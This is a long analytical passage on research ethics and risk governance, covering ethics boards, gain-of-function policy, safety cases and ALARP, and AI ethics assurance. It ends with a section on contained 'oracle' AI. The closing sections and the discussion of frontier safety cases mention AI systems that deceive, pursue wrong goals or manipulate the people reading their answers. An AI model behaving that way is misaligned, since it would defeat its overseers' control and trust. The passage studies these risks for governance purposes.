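The ethics boards' criteria are in federal regulation 45 CFR 46.111, which covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund. A study must meet every criterion, so doing well on one cannot make up for failing another. Suppose researchers want to test a flu vaccine by vaccinating half of a group of volunteers and then infecting all of them. The volunteers will stay in a sealed isolation unit until they are no longer infectious. The unit protects the public, but the board must still consider the following points.

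**Risks to subjects are minimised.** The researchers should choose a mild strain and turn away people with asthma. Where possible, they should use procedures that a patient is already having, such as a routine blood test. The regulation also requires a sound design, because a useless study exposes people to risk for nothing. Suppose 6 of 10 unvaccinated volunteers fall ill and 3 of 10 vaccinated ones do. A gap that large would arise by chance more than a third of the time even if the vaccine did not work, so the trial would have made nine people ill and produced little evidence about the vaccine.

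**Risks are reasonable in relation to benefits.** This requirement is the closest the regulation comes to a test of purpose. The board compares the risks to the volunteers with any benefits to them and with the importance of the knowledge the study is expected to produce. Healthy volunteers get almost no medical benefit from catching flu, and federal guidance does not let boards count payment as a benefit, so the knowledge has to justify the trial. If earlier trials have already shown that the vaccine works, the board should probably refuse, however good the isolation unit is.

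**The selection of subjects is equitable.** Recruiting only at homeless shelters would put the whole burden on people who may find it hard to refuse the money, even if it filled the unit quickly and cheaply. The board must pay special attention to people who are vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, including prisoners, children and people with little money or education.

**Subjects give informed consent.** The researchers must explain the risks and let people withdraw at any time. In this trial, the right to withdraw conflicts with containment, because a volunteer who wants to leave on the third day may be able to infect many other people. The researchers can stop taking samples at once, but they should explain before the trial why a volunteer may not be able to leave the building immediately. Boards may waive consent for some low-risk studies that would otherwise be impracticable.

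The remaining criteria cover documenting consent, monitoring results for signs of danger, and protecting privacy, so keeping the volunteers' records secure is one requirement among several.

Under one clause, the board should not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" when it weighs risks. Suppose economists give poor families a monthly payment and find that the parents work fewer hours. A government might use the result to justify cutting benefits, and the board has to ignore this possibility even though the cuts could hurt far more people than the study helped.

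The clause has a good reason behind it, since a handful of people at a university have no mandate to suppress findings because they dislike the policies that might follow. But it makes the comparison lopsided, because the board considers the importance of the knowledge a study may produce and leaves out the harm others may do with that knowledge. The criterion also refers only to risks to *subjects*, so the regulation does not require the board to weigh the risk to the passengers on the bus, who are not subjects, against the benefits of the trial.

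Boards can also do harm by reviewing too much. In the mid-2000s, more than 100 intensive care units in Michigan tried a short checklist, with items such as washing hands, to prevent infections from catheters. Infection rates fell by about two-thirds. In 2007, federal officials decided that Johns Hopkins University, which ran the study, should not have exempted it from full ethics review, and the hospitals stopped collecting data. The officials reversed their position a few months later. Because the checklist carried almost no risk, the interruption protected hardly anyone, and it may have delayed the checklist's use elsewhere.

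### Research that endangers the public

A very dangerous experiment can fall outside the remit of ethics boards because it has no human subjects. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, the best animal model for human flu. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread from person to person. The teams wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread easily that way. Scientists call such work gain-of-function research because it gives a microbe a new or stronger ability.

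Much of the argument was about containment. Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, reports that critics wanted this work done at BSL-4, the highest level, while Fouchier's team had used enhanced BSL-3. Fouchier's defenders replied that his extra precautions, including vaccinating the staff, made the laboratory about as safe as BSL-4. Others worried that a strict rule would shut out scientists in poorer countries, which have few such laboratories.

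Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that a year of such work in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic, or an average of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. Fouchier took his own laboratory's precautions into account and estimated less than one pandemic in 33 billion years. His estimate would make accidents in his laboratory a negligible concern, but if Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper estimate is right, making the laboratory 100 times safer would still leave an average of 14,000 deaths for each year of work.

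Safer laboratories would not have ended the dispute, because the published methods could help someone make a weapon or encourage scientists in less safe laboratories to repeat the experiments. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, first recommended publishing the papers without their methods and then, in 2012, approved full publication of revised versions. Critics also doubted that the work would improve vaccines or help anyone spot a dangerous strain in time, and without those benefits even a small risk would be hard to justify.

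In October 2014, after accidents involving anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 in government laboratories, the Obama administration paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. In May 2016 the biosecurity board reported that some life sciences studies should not be conducted because their potential benefits do not justify the potential risks. It thought these might include some gain-of-function studies and recommended judging each case on legal, ethical and social grounds as well as scientific merit. Funding resumed in December 2017 under a review process that required the research to be "ethically justifiable".

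Selgelid, a bioethicist, had written his analysis for the board. He proposed eight principles:

- the importance of the research question
- a reasonable expectation that the study will answer it and bring benefits greater than the risks
- the minimisation of risk, including the use of safer methods where they would work as well
- how manageable the remaining risks are
- a fair distribution of risks and benefits, with compensation for harm
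- decisions that reflect the public's values and attitude to risk
- good evidence on all of these points
- consultation with other countries, since a pandemic would not respect borders

Containment mostly affects the third and fourth principles, and it also influences the balance of benefits and risks. Selgelid uses the principles to place each study on a spectrum from praiseworthy to unacceptable, not as conditions that a study must meet. This is realistic, because hardly any research would score well on all eight. But a funder has to approve or reject a study, and the framework includes no threshold for doing so. It also seems to allow excellent containment to compensate for a rather unimportant research question.

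Nicholas Evans, Lipsitch and Meira Levinson proposed a stricter approach in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2015. They started from the Nuremberg Code, which American judges wrote in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners. Under the Code, an experiment on people must promise results for the good of society that no other method could provide, and its risk must not exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem. The three argued that both tests should also apply to research that threatens public health, even if it has no human subjects, since an escaped virus can kill people who never volunteered for the experiment's risk.

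The whole Code could not be applied in this way, because its first rule is voluntary consent and nobody can ask several billion people to consent to a ferret study. Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson therefore extend only the tests of necessity and proportion, and only to the small class of experiments that could cause widespread harm. This narrow scope also answers much of the worry that a right against risk would forbid almost everything.

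The necessity test is hard to apply because a flu researcher can nearly always define the question so narrowly that only one experiment will answer it. For example, the only way to find out whether a particular virus can acquire airborne spread in ferrets is to try it. But there are many safer ways to study the broader question of how to prepare for a flu pandemic, such as working on vaccines that protect against most strains. Reviewers therefore have to decide which question matters before they can decide whether the experiment is necessary.

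### American policy since May 2025

President Trump signed an executive order in May 2025 that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a new policy within months. At the signing, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya said that the research "does not protect us from pandemics", that it might cause a leak, and that the public could now say "no, don't take this risk" (Reason, 2025). These reasons concern, in turn, the purpose of the research, its containment, and who should decide whether to take the risk.

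In June 2025, NIH issued a notice, listed in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), telling researchers how it would end or suspend dangerous gain-of-function research. Reason reported that September that the deadlines for the new policy had passed and that there were signs NIH was still funding risky virus research. The full policy was published on 20 July 2026. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls it the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research.

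The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that some research should not take place "in any circumstance". It bans federal funding for work that is likely to produce any of seven results and could have serious consequences for society. These results include making a microbe spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. If a project might produce one of these results, a single national body must review it before an agency can fund it. That body must include experts in ethics and public health as well as biosafety.

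The policy requires researchers whose project might cross into dangerous gain-of-function research to submit a plan with safeguards such as locked laboratories and strong cybersecurity. The plan must ensure that no such research happens, and it is expressly "not a plan on how to allow for" it. Even researchers with a BSL-4 laboratory cannot get permission on the strength of their containment.

Still, the ban is less absolute than its opening wording. Under a footnote, reviewers should weigh the benefits of research that contributes to vaccines and treatments. The definition also depends on whether the work "could" have serious consequences, so a determined applicant might argue that excellent containment rules them out. Privately funded laboratories are largely outside the policy, which states that stopping them would require new legislation. The policy also doesn't ban purely computational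 work, such as designing new microbes, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns.

Agencies also may not fund life sciences research in "countries of concern", even in a laboratory with excellent containment. The rule exists partly because a foreign government might misuse what it learns.

Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports that infectious disease experts have objected that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for the next outbreak. The objection is serious because people who would die for lack of a vaccine count as much as those who would die from a leak. How many people the ban might harm will depend largely on how reviewers apply the exception for treatments. The agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed rules, and the 2025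 suspension remains in force until the rules and the review system are in place.

### Mirror life and smallpox

The American ban covers the creation of mirror organisms. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand, and living things use almost exclusively one of them. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. No one can make one yet, but it could be dangerous. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect it, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it.

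In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to build mirror cells, argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They applied this even to bacteria with built-in safeguards, such as dependence on a nutrient not found in nature, because a safeguard might fail or someone might remove it. They were willing to let research on individual mirror molecules continue, since those cannot reproduce and may be useful as drugs.

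The scientists' objection to mirror life is mostly an extreme version of the worry that containment might fail, rather than a view that mirror life should not exist even if contained. If someone could guarantee that a mirror bacterium would never leave its flask and that nobody would copy the method, most of their objection would disappear, but they think nobody can guarantee this. When one escape could cause irreversible harm across the world and the benefits are modest, a sensible containment policy may be not to make the organism at all.

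The remaining stocks of smallpox virus raise a different issue, which is whether to keep the virus at all. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the 20th century, and the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980. Two laboratories officially keep the virus, one in Atlanta and one near Novosibirsk in Russia, and WHO teams inspect both. In 1996 WHO's member states recommended destroying the stocks by June 1999, but they have repeatedly postponed the destruction to allow research on tests, vaccines and drugs.

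One argument for destroying the remaining stocks of smallpox virus is that they could leak. The last person to die of smallpox, Janet Parker, caught it in 1978 in a building at the University of Birmingham where scientists were studying the virus. In 2014 workers found forgotten vials of the virus in a storeroom on the NIH campus near Washington, so official inventories are not completely reliable either.

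But other arguments against keeping the smallpox virus would remain even if both laboratories were perfectly secure. Donald Henderson, who had led the eradication campaign, wanted the world to destroy the virus and then treat possession of it as a crime against humanity. That rule is harder to defend while two powerful countries keep their own stocks. People in the countries that suffered most from smallpox may also ask why the United States and Russia should hold the virus on everyone's behalf. The need for the stocks may also end, since they have already helped scientists develop drugs that the United States has now approved. Each new project therefore needs its own justification.

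The strongest reply is that destroying the official smallpox stocks would not remove the threat. Canadian scientists showed in 2016 that they could build the related horsepox virus from DNA fragments bought by mail, for about $100,000. If somebody could recreate smallpox the same way, doctors might need better drugs, and researchers might need the real virus to test them. That is a good reason to keep the stocks only if the research requires live virus.

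### Contained use and release in Europe

Under Directive 2009/41/EC, which covers genetically modified microbes in European laboratories and factories, containment nearly settles whether work may go ahead. Whoever is responsible for the work assesses the risks to health and the environment, puts the work in one of four classes and applies the matching level of containment, much as the Asilomar conference proposed. Once a laboratory has notified the authorities about its premises, it can start new projects in the lowest class without telling them each time. Work in the two highest classes needs written consent. Member states can choose whether to consult the public, and the directive does not require anyone to show that the work is useful.

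Directive 2001/18/EC, which applies when someone releases a modified organism, requires much more. A company that wants to plant a modified maize has to assess delayed and indirect effects, for instance on farmers' use of weedkiller or on insects that feed on the crop. The authorities must consult the public on field trials. To sell the maize, the company also needs a monitoring plan and labels, and the first consent lasts for at most ten years. The directive also lets governments consider ethical questions.

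A 2015 amendment went further and let member states ban the cultivation of an approved crop for reasons unrelated to its safety, such as land use, farm policy or the effect on the local economy. More than half of them soon used the new rules to keep modified crops out of all or part of their territory.

It makes sense to ask fewer questions about work in a laboratory than about a release into a field. Neighbouring farmers have little reason to object to a microbe that stays in a steel tank and that they do not have to eat, but they may have to live with one in a field whether they agree or not. Requiring every scientist to prove the social value of a harmless experiment would take a lot of time and prevent very little harm.

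Norway also assesses purpose directly. Its Gene Technology Act of 1993 aims to ensure that the use of modified organisms is ethically justifiable and socially acceptable. When officials decide whether to allow a release, they must give considerable weight to whether it will benefit society and promote sustainable development, as well as to its safety. A safe crop could therefore be refused because it offers Norwegians nothing they need. The standard is not always demanding, since Norway has allowed imports of carnations with genetically altered colours. The benefit test applies only to release, so a Norwegian laboratory that keeps its modified bacteria in an approved, enclosed facility does not have to prove that society needs them.

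## Safety cases: what an acceptable-risk argument proves

A safety case for an oil platform only has to show that the platform is acceptably safe. Unlike a Norwegian official reviewing a genetically modified crop, the engineer who reviews the safety case usually does not have to consider whether society needs the platform. AI developers have started to use safety cases too. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include them in their policies for advanced models.

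### The parts of a safety case

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that detailed rules soon go out of date in a changing industry, so the regulator sets a goal, and the operator, who knows the system best, has to show how it meets that goal. Offshore oil and gas adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, and high-rise housing did so after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

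One of their examples is a satellite that uses a neural network to spot wildfires and alert the emergency services. Its operator could build a safety case from these parts:

- a top claim that the alert system is acceptably safe
- the context, which covers what the system is, which region it watches and who receives the alerts
- the hazards, which are that the emergency services miss a real fire or go to one that does not exist
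- sub-claims that the system locates a fire to within 200 metres, reports it within three hours of its start, detects 95% of the active fires in its images, and raises no more false alarms than an existing service, which averages 52 a month
- evidence for each sub-claim, such as test results

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which the University of York developed in the 1990s. Claims branch downwards until they end in evidence. The notation also has a symbol for assumptions, which the writer relies on but does not support.

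A safety case applies only to the use and setting it describes. If the operator pointed the satellite at a region with different vegetation, the old test results might no longer hold.

In the wildfire example, the safety case also covers much of the satellite's purpose. The satellite exists to protect people, so failing to find fires is a hazard. If nobody objects to the satellite on other grounds, good evidence that it finds fires nearly settles whether to use it.

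An unexamined assumption can ruin a safety case. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who wrote the safety case had treated the work as a paperwork exercise and assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for 30 years.

### Tolerable risk and the ALARP rule

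No test can show that a risk is zero, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, proposed an answer for nuclear power stations in 1988 and extended it to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It divides risks into three bands:

- A yearly chance of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits.
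- A yearly chance below about 1 in 1,000,000 is broadly acceptable, and regulators do not usually ask for more.
- Anything in between is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

The test for ALARP comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when an underground roadway collapsed. An operator has to keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose a new valve on a gas platform costs £300,000 and prevents an expected 0.1 deaths over its working life. If society values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is worth £200,000. The operator has to fit the valve because £300,000 is not grossly more than £200,000. If the valve cost £20 million, the operator could refuse.

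The gain in this calculation is the benefit of the valve, not of the gas. The benefit of the activity is considered earlier, in judging which risks are tolerable. The HSE describes a tolerable risk as one that society is willing to live with to secure certain benefits, provided that someone is controlling it properly. The HSE therefore made a general judgement about how much risk people would accept in return for what industry provides, and an individual operator applying ALARP does not have to show that its own platform provides any benefit.

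People disagree about who should accept the remaining risk. *Safe, Ethical and Sustainable* (McDermid, Burton and Porter, 2023) places society's expectations about acceptable risk at the level of governance, alongside laws and national standards. It assigns the choice of the kind of system to managers and the analysis of the design to engineers. In its example, a city wants to replace its 50 diesel buses with self-driving electric vehicles. Transport planners compare several mixes of vehicles, and the council chooses one.

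Feakins and colleagues want regulators, users and developers to help decide how much residual risk to tolerate. But a "risk owner" then decides whether to accept a particular risk or spend more on reducing it. For a frontier model, the risk owner would often be the company that wants to release it.

ALARP also works badly for the worst dangers. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, a standard risk assessment would seem to give that outcome infinite severity. They think ALARP eases the problem because the risk owner can stop when further precautions would be grossly disproportionate. But if the loss is infinite, no finite cost is disproportionate, so the risk owner can never stop. A firm upper limit on the probability, like the HSE's, would be more useful, if someone can estimate that probability.

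### A safety case for the fraud-scoring model

The benefits agency with the fraud-scoring model could write a good safety case for its protected system. Suppose the agency counts only a leak of the scores as harm, with the same 0.1% yearly chance and £100,000 expected cost as before. British law applies ALARP to health and safety rather than data, but the agency could use the same reasoning.

The agency considers two further protections. Monitoring the staff who can copy the file would cost £60,000 a year and halve the chance of a leak, saving £50,000. This costs only slightly more than it saves, so the agency does it. Moving the model to a purpose-built site would cost £2 million a year and cut the chance from 0.05% to 0.01%, saving £40,000. That is 50 times more than it saves, so the agency can reasonably decline.

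| Part of the case | What the agency writes | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The model is acceptably safe to run once a year on the protected system | The sub-claims |
| Context | The model version, the site, the staff, and a leak as the only harm | A description of the system |
| Sub-claim | Outsiders are very unlikely to get the file | Penetration tests |
| Sub-claim | Staff are very unlikely to take the file unnoticed | Access logs and a simulated theft |
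| Sub-claim | The remaining risk is ALARP | The two cost calculations |
| Assumption | Scoring every claimant is worth doing | None |

An assessor could check every line except the last. The ALARP calculations don't help check it because they leave out the £12 million a year that the model recovers. If the model recovered nothing, the calculations and the strength of the safety case would be the same.

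The agency could improve its case by counting wrongful freezes as harm too. ALARP would then clearly require officials to check each flag before freezing payments, because the checks would save claimants far more than they cost. A safety case with a broad enough list of harms can therefore protect people from what a system does inside its bounds. But honest claimants would still lose £5 million a year, and the agency would still be assuming that catching fraud this way is worth it.

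A nuclear operator's safety case can reasonably take the value of the reactor for granted because a minister has already approved that use of nuclear technology. A frontier AI developer who adopts the safety case method usually cannot rely on such a decision, because the main laws on frontier models do not require one.

### The ethics assurance pattern

One way to fill the gap is to include the purpose in the argument and require evidence for it. *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2023) offers a template, illustrated with an imaginary robo-taxi service that carries passengers from a city's main railway station.

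The top claim is that using the system for its intended purpose will be ethically acceptable in its intended setting. "Ethically acceptable" here means that the people affected could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. Anybody can object to anything, so an objection counts as reasonable only if the objector is looking for terms that others could also accept. This standard comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon.

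The team writing the case starts with the benefits, listing everyone who might gain from the taxis, including passengers, pedestrians, workers, the manufacturer, the operator and the city council. For each group, the team has to establish what the benefit is, how likely it is and how much it matters to them, and then keep checking that they receive it. A claim that the taxis make streets safer would need evidence from trials, while a claim about convenience might rest on talking to passengers. At this stage, the benefits agency would have to show that its model recovers £12 million.

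The team then examines harm in much the same way, and considers far more than physical injury. The taxis might invade people's privacy, put drivers out of work, or be worse at recognising pedestrians who differ from those in the training data. The team controls each hazard as far as it can and records the remaining risk.

The third part concerns human autonomy, meaning people's ability to live by their own reasons. The taxis should not manipulate or deceive people, and should respond to what passengers care about. A lone passenger at night, for example, may not want the taxi to pick up a drunken stag party. People need a way to stop or avoid a malfunctioning taxi. They should also be able to give or refuse informed consent, although Porter and colleagues would let a trustworthy regulator consent for them where asking everyone is not feasible.

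Each part produces a table, and the team uses all three to support a claim about justice, which sits directly beneath the top claim. The justice claim is that benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy fall equitably on everyone affected. The team has to show three things:

- **No group is in an unacceptable position.** Nobody should bear only risk, receive a minimal benefit without compensation, or have their autonomy unduly limited. Taxi drivers who lose their jobs might be owed retraining. If the team cannot fix such a problem, the working assumption is that deployment would be unacceptable.
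- **The system does not entrench existing inequalities.** It might do so if disabled passengers could not use it, or if poorer residents had to travel further to find affordable transport.
- **The people involved can endorse the result.** The team and representatives of the affected groups go back and forth between ethical principles, practical facts and their own judgements, and propose changes until nobody has to make an unpalatable compromise.

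Showing that an AI deployment is legitimate is much more demanding than making an ordinary safety case. Excellent security cannot make up for a useless product, because the claim that the product is beneficial needs its own evidence.

None of the template's parts directly examines whether the decision-maker has the authority to deploy the system. Claimants could reasonably object that an unelected contractor sets the score at which the fraud model flags them, but nothing in the template would prompt the team to look for that objection. Porter and colleagues also leave responsibility for a later, separate argument because it raises complicated legal questions.

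### The Dora trial

Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics in conversation*, tried the template on Dora, an automated voice agent that phones patients for routine medical conversations. Twelve NHS trusts had commissioned Dora from its developer, Ufonia, and its best-established use was checking on people after cataract surgery. Researchers from York and Ufonia staff worked through the argument in four workshops.

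They had good evidence for some of the benefits. In a review of 1,015 consecutive calls, 742 patients completed the conversation, and 445 of them no longer needed an appointment with a clinician. A separate study compared Dora's recommendations with those of an eye doctor who had not seen Dora's. Dora caught 94% of the patients who needed attention and correctly cleared 86% of those who did not. The financial evidence was weaker. An economic analysis compared 92 Dora follow-ups with 97 standard ones and put the total saving at about £2,550.

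The most useful finding concerned clinicians, whom the existing work on risk had considered less fully than patients, hospitals or Ufonia. If Dora handles the easy calls, doctors may see only difficult cases and burn out faster, and trainees may lose a chance to practise. The hospital decides whether to use Dora, so an individual clinician generally cannot refuse. Once Dora has a list of patients, it can call 80 at the same time, and nobody can step into every conversation. Clinicians could still get the blame when something goes wrong. Kaas and colleagues call someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a machine they barely control.

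Workshop participants also identified patients who might get worse care, such as people who speak little English or have complicated needs. These patients could still benefit, because Dora freed up appointments. In one cataract service, the average wait for a follow-up fell from six weeks towards a target of three to four. The participants suggested offering patients a human caller or a number to ring with concerns, and making it clear who is responsible for Dora's mistakes.

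Their overall verdict was cautiously favourable. They found no group clearly in an unacceptable position, but they assumed that the limits on patients' and clinicians' autonomy were not "undue", which remained an open question. The hardest value judgement had again become an assumption, though this time the participants had noticed and planned to discuss it with more people.

The trial is fairly good evidence that the template can reveal problems safety work overlooks, but weak evidence that it would stop a bad deployment, because Dora was already in routine use and the results were interim. The workshops had not yet included patient representatives, frontline clinicians or regulators.

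Dora has also changed since then. According to AI Engineer's *Shipping AI to a Million Patients Without an A/B Test* (2026), it now uses large language models and explains lens options to cataract patients before their appointments. Dora has more opportunity to influence patients when explaining a choice than when checking on a healing eye, so Ufonia would need to revisit the argument about autonomy.

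### Joining the ethical and technical arguments

A company could write an ethics case and a safety case as separate documents and never compare them. Habli and colleagues connect them in what they call the BIG argument, for "balanced, integrated and grounded". It has three levels:

- At the top is the ethical argument, based on the template from Porter and colleagues.
- Below it are arguments about whole systems, such as a self-driving ferry together with its crew and the waters where it operates.
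- At the bottom are arguments about the AI models inside those systems. A model trained for one task needs evidence about its data and performance. A general-purpose model needs evidence about its dangerous capabilities and guardrails, for example from red teams.

Evidence from one level can refine the claims at another. In an example from Habli and colleagues, a model that recommends treatment for sepsis might suggest a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. Clinicians can identify this danger, and engineers can then penalise the model for such recommendations during training.

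In this structure, the benefits agency's penetration tests would support a low-level claim about containment, which would help to support a claim about harm. The agency would still need to support the claims about benefit, autonomy and justice before it could establish the top-level claim.

Ethical principles are hard to turn into something an engineer can build, and Habli and colleagues acknowledge that few practical methods exist for doing so. They describe a robot that helps people with limited mobility get dressed at home, and that can also control the curtains and call a support team. To protect someone's privacy, the robot might need to close the curtains before they undress, but to respect their autonomy, it might need to open them on request. Researchers have developed a formal language for writing such rules and software for detecting conflicts between them, but people have to decide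 which rule takes priority.

### Safety cases for frontier models

Most safety cases for frontier AI cover only part of the BIG argument. Two papers from 2024 shaped the field. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, Joshua Clymer and colleagues defined a safety case as a rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm if deployed in a particular setting. They concentrated on catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A developer might argue, for example, that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, or that external controls would prevent one. In *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, Marie Buhl and colleagues considered a broader set of dangers and described a safety case as an argument that a system is "safe enough to deploy in a given way." Under either definition, a developer could complete a safety case without showing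 that anyone benefits from the model.

Feakins and colleagues criticise this literature from the perspective of traditional safety engineering. Clymer and Buhl justify safety cases partly by the record of such cases in industries like nuclear power and aviation. That record is relevant only if AI developers also adopt the methods behind it, and Feakins and colleagues think developers mostly have not.

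Their main complaint is that developers tend to build a model, test it and only then argue that it is safe because they found nothing seriously wrong. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and testing it against bird strikes is only one step. A frontier developer should likewise document its choices about training data, design and organisation from the start, and keep the case up to date until it retires the model.

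They also question how developers decide what counts as a hazard. Suppose a developer has accidentally trained a model to pursue the wrong goal. If only catastrophes count, it is unclear whether this is a hazard from the start or only once the model could cause billions of dollars in damage, and who should decide. A similar problem arises with contained systems that do widespread but moderate harm. If the definition of a hazard excludes such harm, the finished safety case will contain no evidence of it.

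Feakins and colleagues sketch a better case, with evidence from development, deployment and later monitoring. Its top claim is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and it covers the dangers of deceptive behaviour and help with weapons of mass destruction. This would be a considerable improvement in safety engineering, but it includes no claim that the model is worth having. Habli helped write both this sketch and the ethics template, so the omission probably reflects the sketch's narrower aim rather than a belief that purpose is irrelevant.

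In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) design reusable templates based on a review of 112 studies. Their five types of argument include "normative" ones, so a safety case can in principle appeal to values. They also recognise that developers often have no correct answer to test against, and instead argue that a system is no worse than what it replaces. One of their examples is an AI system that a government uses to evaluate tenders. A comparison with human evaluators could show that the software makes no more mistakes than they do. It would not answer the objection of a losing bidder who thinks the old process was unfair too, or that a person should make the decision.

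Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that people may approve safety cases they do not understand, especially now that AI can produce coherent documents quickly. They list four things a decision-maker must understand: the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision itself, and how that decision is framed. The decision-maker would write a statement about each, show that they can explain and challenge it, and admit what they do not understand.

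They tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants to use a frontier coding agent, and it led them to change the system and the decision as well as the safety argument. They also designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding but did not try them on anyone. The proposal is useful here because it separates the safety argument from the decision. A manager could understand every claim about the coding agent's security without considering whether the company should use it. But the method assesses only whether someone understands the decision, not whether they have the right to make it.

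### Evidence for ethical claims

Engineers can measure the damage a bird strike does to a propeller, but no comparable test can show that a limit on someone's autonomy is undue. Porter and colleagues admit that they lack agreed measures for many non-physical harms, and Kaas and colleagues add that no common scale exists for comparing a patient's health with a trainee's lost experience.

Many ethical claims depend partly on facts, which is a reason to include them in an engineering document. Ufonia could count how many patients no longer needed an appointment, and the benefits agency could count how many honest people it flagged. Excluding ethical claims would also suggest that engineering evidence is more solid than it is. According to Feakins and colleagues, the vast majority of analysis in frontier safety cases is qualitative. Habli and colleagues acknowledge critics who say there is little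 robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation.

The objection is right that an ethics case cannot prove to someone with different values that a distribution is fair. But it can show who loses, how much, and what reason the developer gives them. If the agency had to write down that it had no evidence for scoring everyone instead of investigating suspects, its critics would at least know what to challenge.

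### Developers as judges of their own purpose

A developer has a motive to find that its own product is beneficial. Three of the six people who wrote up the Dora trial worked for Ufonia. Porter and colleagues recognise that the richest and loudest parties may dominate the discussion. They want the most vulnerable groups to be adequately represented, and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion honest. But an ethicist whom the developer chooses and pays may not be very independent.

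Developers also write their own safety cases, but in established industries a regulator can usually reject them. Radiation law similarly leaves the decision about purpose to a minister who is separate from the promoters. A voluntary ethics case has no such reviewer, and it could do harm if the public mistook it for outside approval. Without outside review, it is useful mainly as disclosure, because it gives journalists, patients or legislators something specific to dispute. The developer should not be able to cite it as proof that the deployment is legitimate.

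### Keeping the safety finding clear

Some engineers may fear that a wider case would hide safety problems. Suppose a hospital's model saves many lives but has weak security. If the case gave a single overall verdict, people could overlook the weak security because of the lives saved, even though the hospital might be able to fix it cheaply. A narrow safety case would make the problem obvious, and Habli and colleagues agree that narrowly focused studies can provide stronger and more detailed evidence.

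The ethics template partly deals with this by requiring the team to support its claims about benefit, harm and autonomy separately before it considers any trade-offs. An assessor can then read the argument about harm on its own. Some overlap is unavoidable, though. If a hospital relies on doctors to catch a model's mistakes, the doctors need enough freedom to overrule it, so their autonomy is also a safety matter.

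The HSE's upper limit suggests a further protection, because benefits cannot normally excuse a risk above it. A regulator could set a minimum standard of security in the same way, and publish its finding on security separately from any judgement about purpose. The benefits agency might then meet the security standard but fail the judgement about purpose, and claimants would know that better security would not solve the problem.

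## Alignment arguments that treat containment as permission

Alignment researchers and AI developers rarely publish separate findings on whether a system is secure and whether its purpose is legitimate. Many of their arguments go straight from evidence that a system is under control to a decision to use it. Some of these writers meant to address only containment and left the question of purpose to someone else, while others wrote procedures that don't require anyone to answer it.

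### Confined question-answering systems

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers suggested that people might safely study a machine more intelligent than themselves by building it inside a simulated world, watching how it behaved, and letting it into the real world only if it seemed benign. Ideally, nothing would get out of the simulation. Chalmers called that ideal "impossible, or at least pointless", because a system is useless to people unless it affects them, and even looking at it lets information out.

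Two years later, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined a more practical design in *Thinking Inside the Box*. Their Oracle AI "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They considered ways of controlling it, such as isolating the computer, restricting how its operators talk to it and shaping its goals. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous, partly because it might manipulate the people who read its answers.

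Suppose the controls worked perfectly. An operator could then argue:

1. The oracle affects the world only through its answers.
2. The operators read each answer and decide what to do about it.
3. So the oracle causes no harm that the operators do not choose.
4. So the operators may use the oracle.

Inferring permission from containment requires a further premise, that whatever the operators choose to do is acceptable. If a government locks an oracle (an AI that only answers questions) in a bunker and asks it how to break a strike, the containment is designed to let the government receive the answer, which it can then use. Restricting the oracle to yes-or-no answers would not help much, because twenty such answers are enough to pick one plan from a list of 1,048,576 (2^20).

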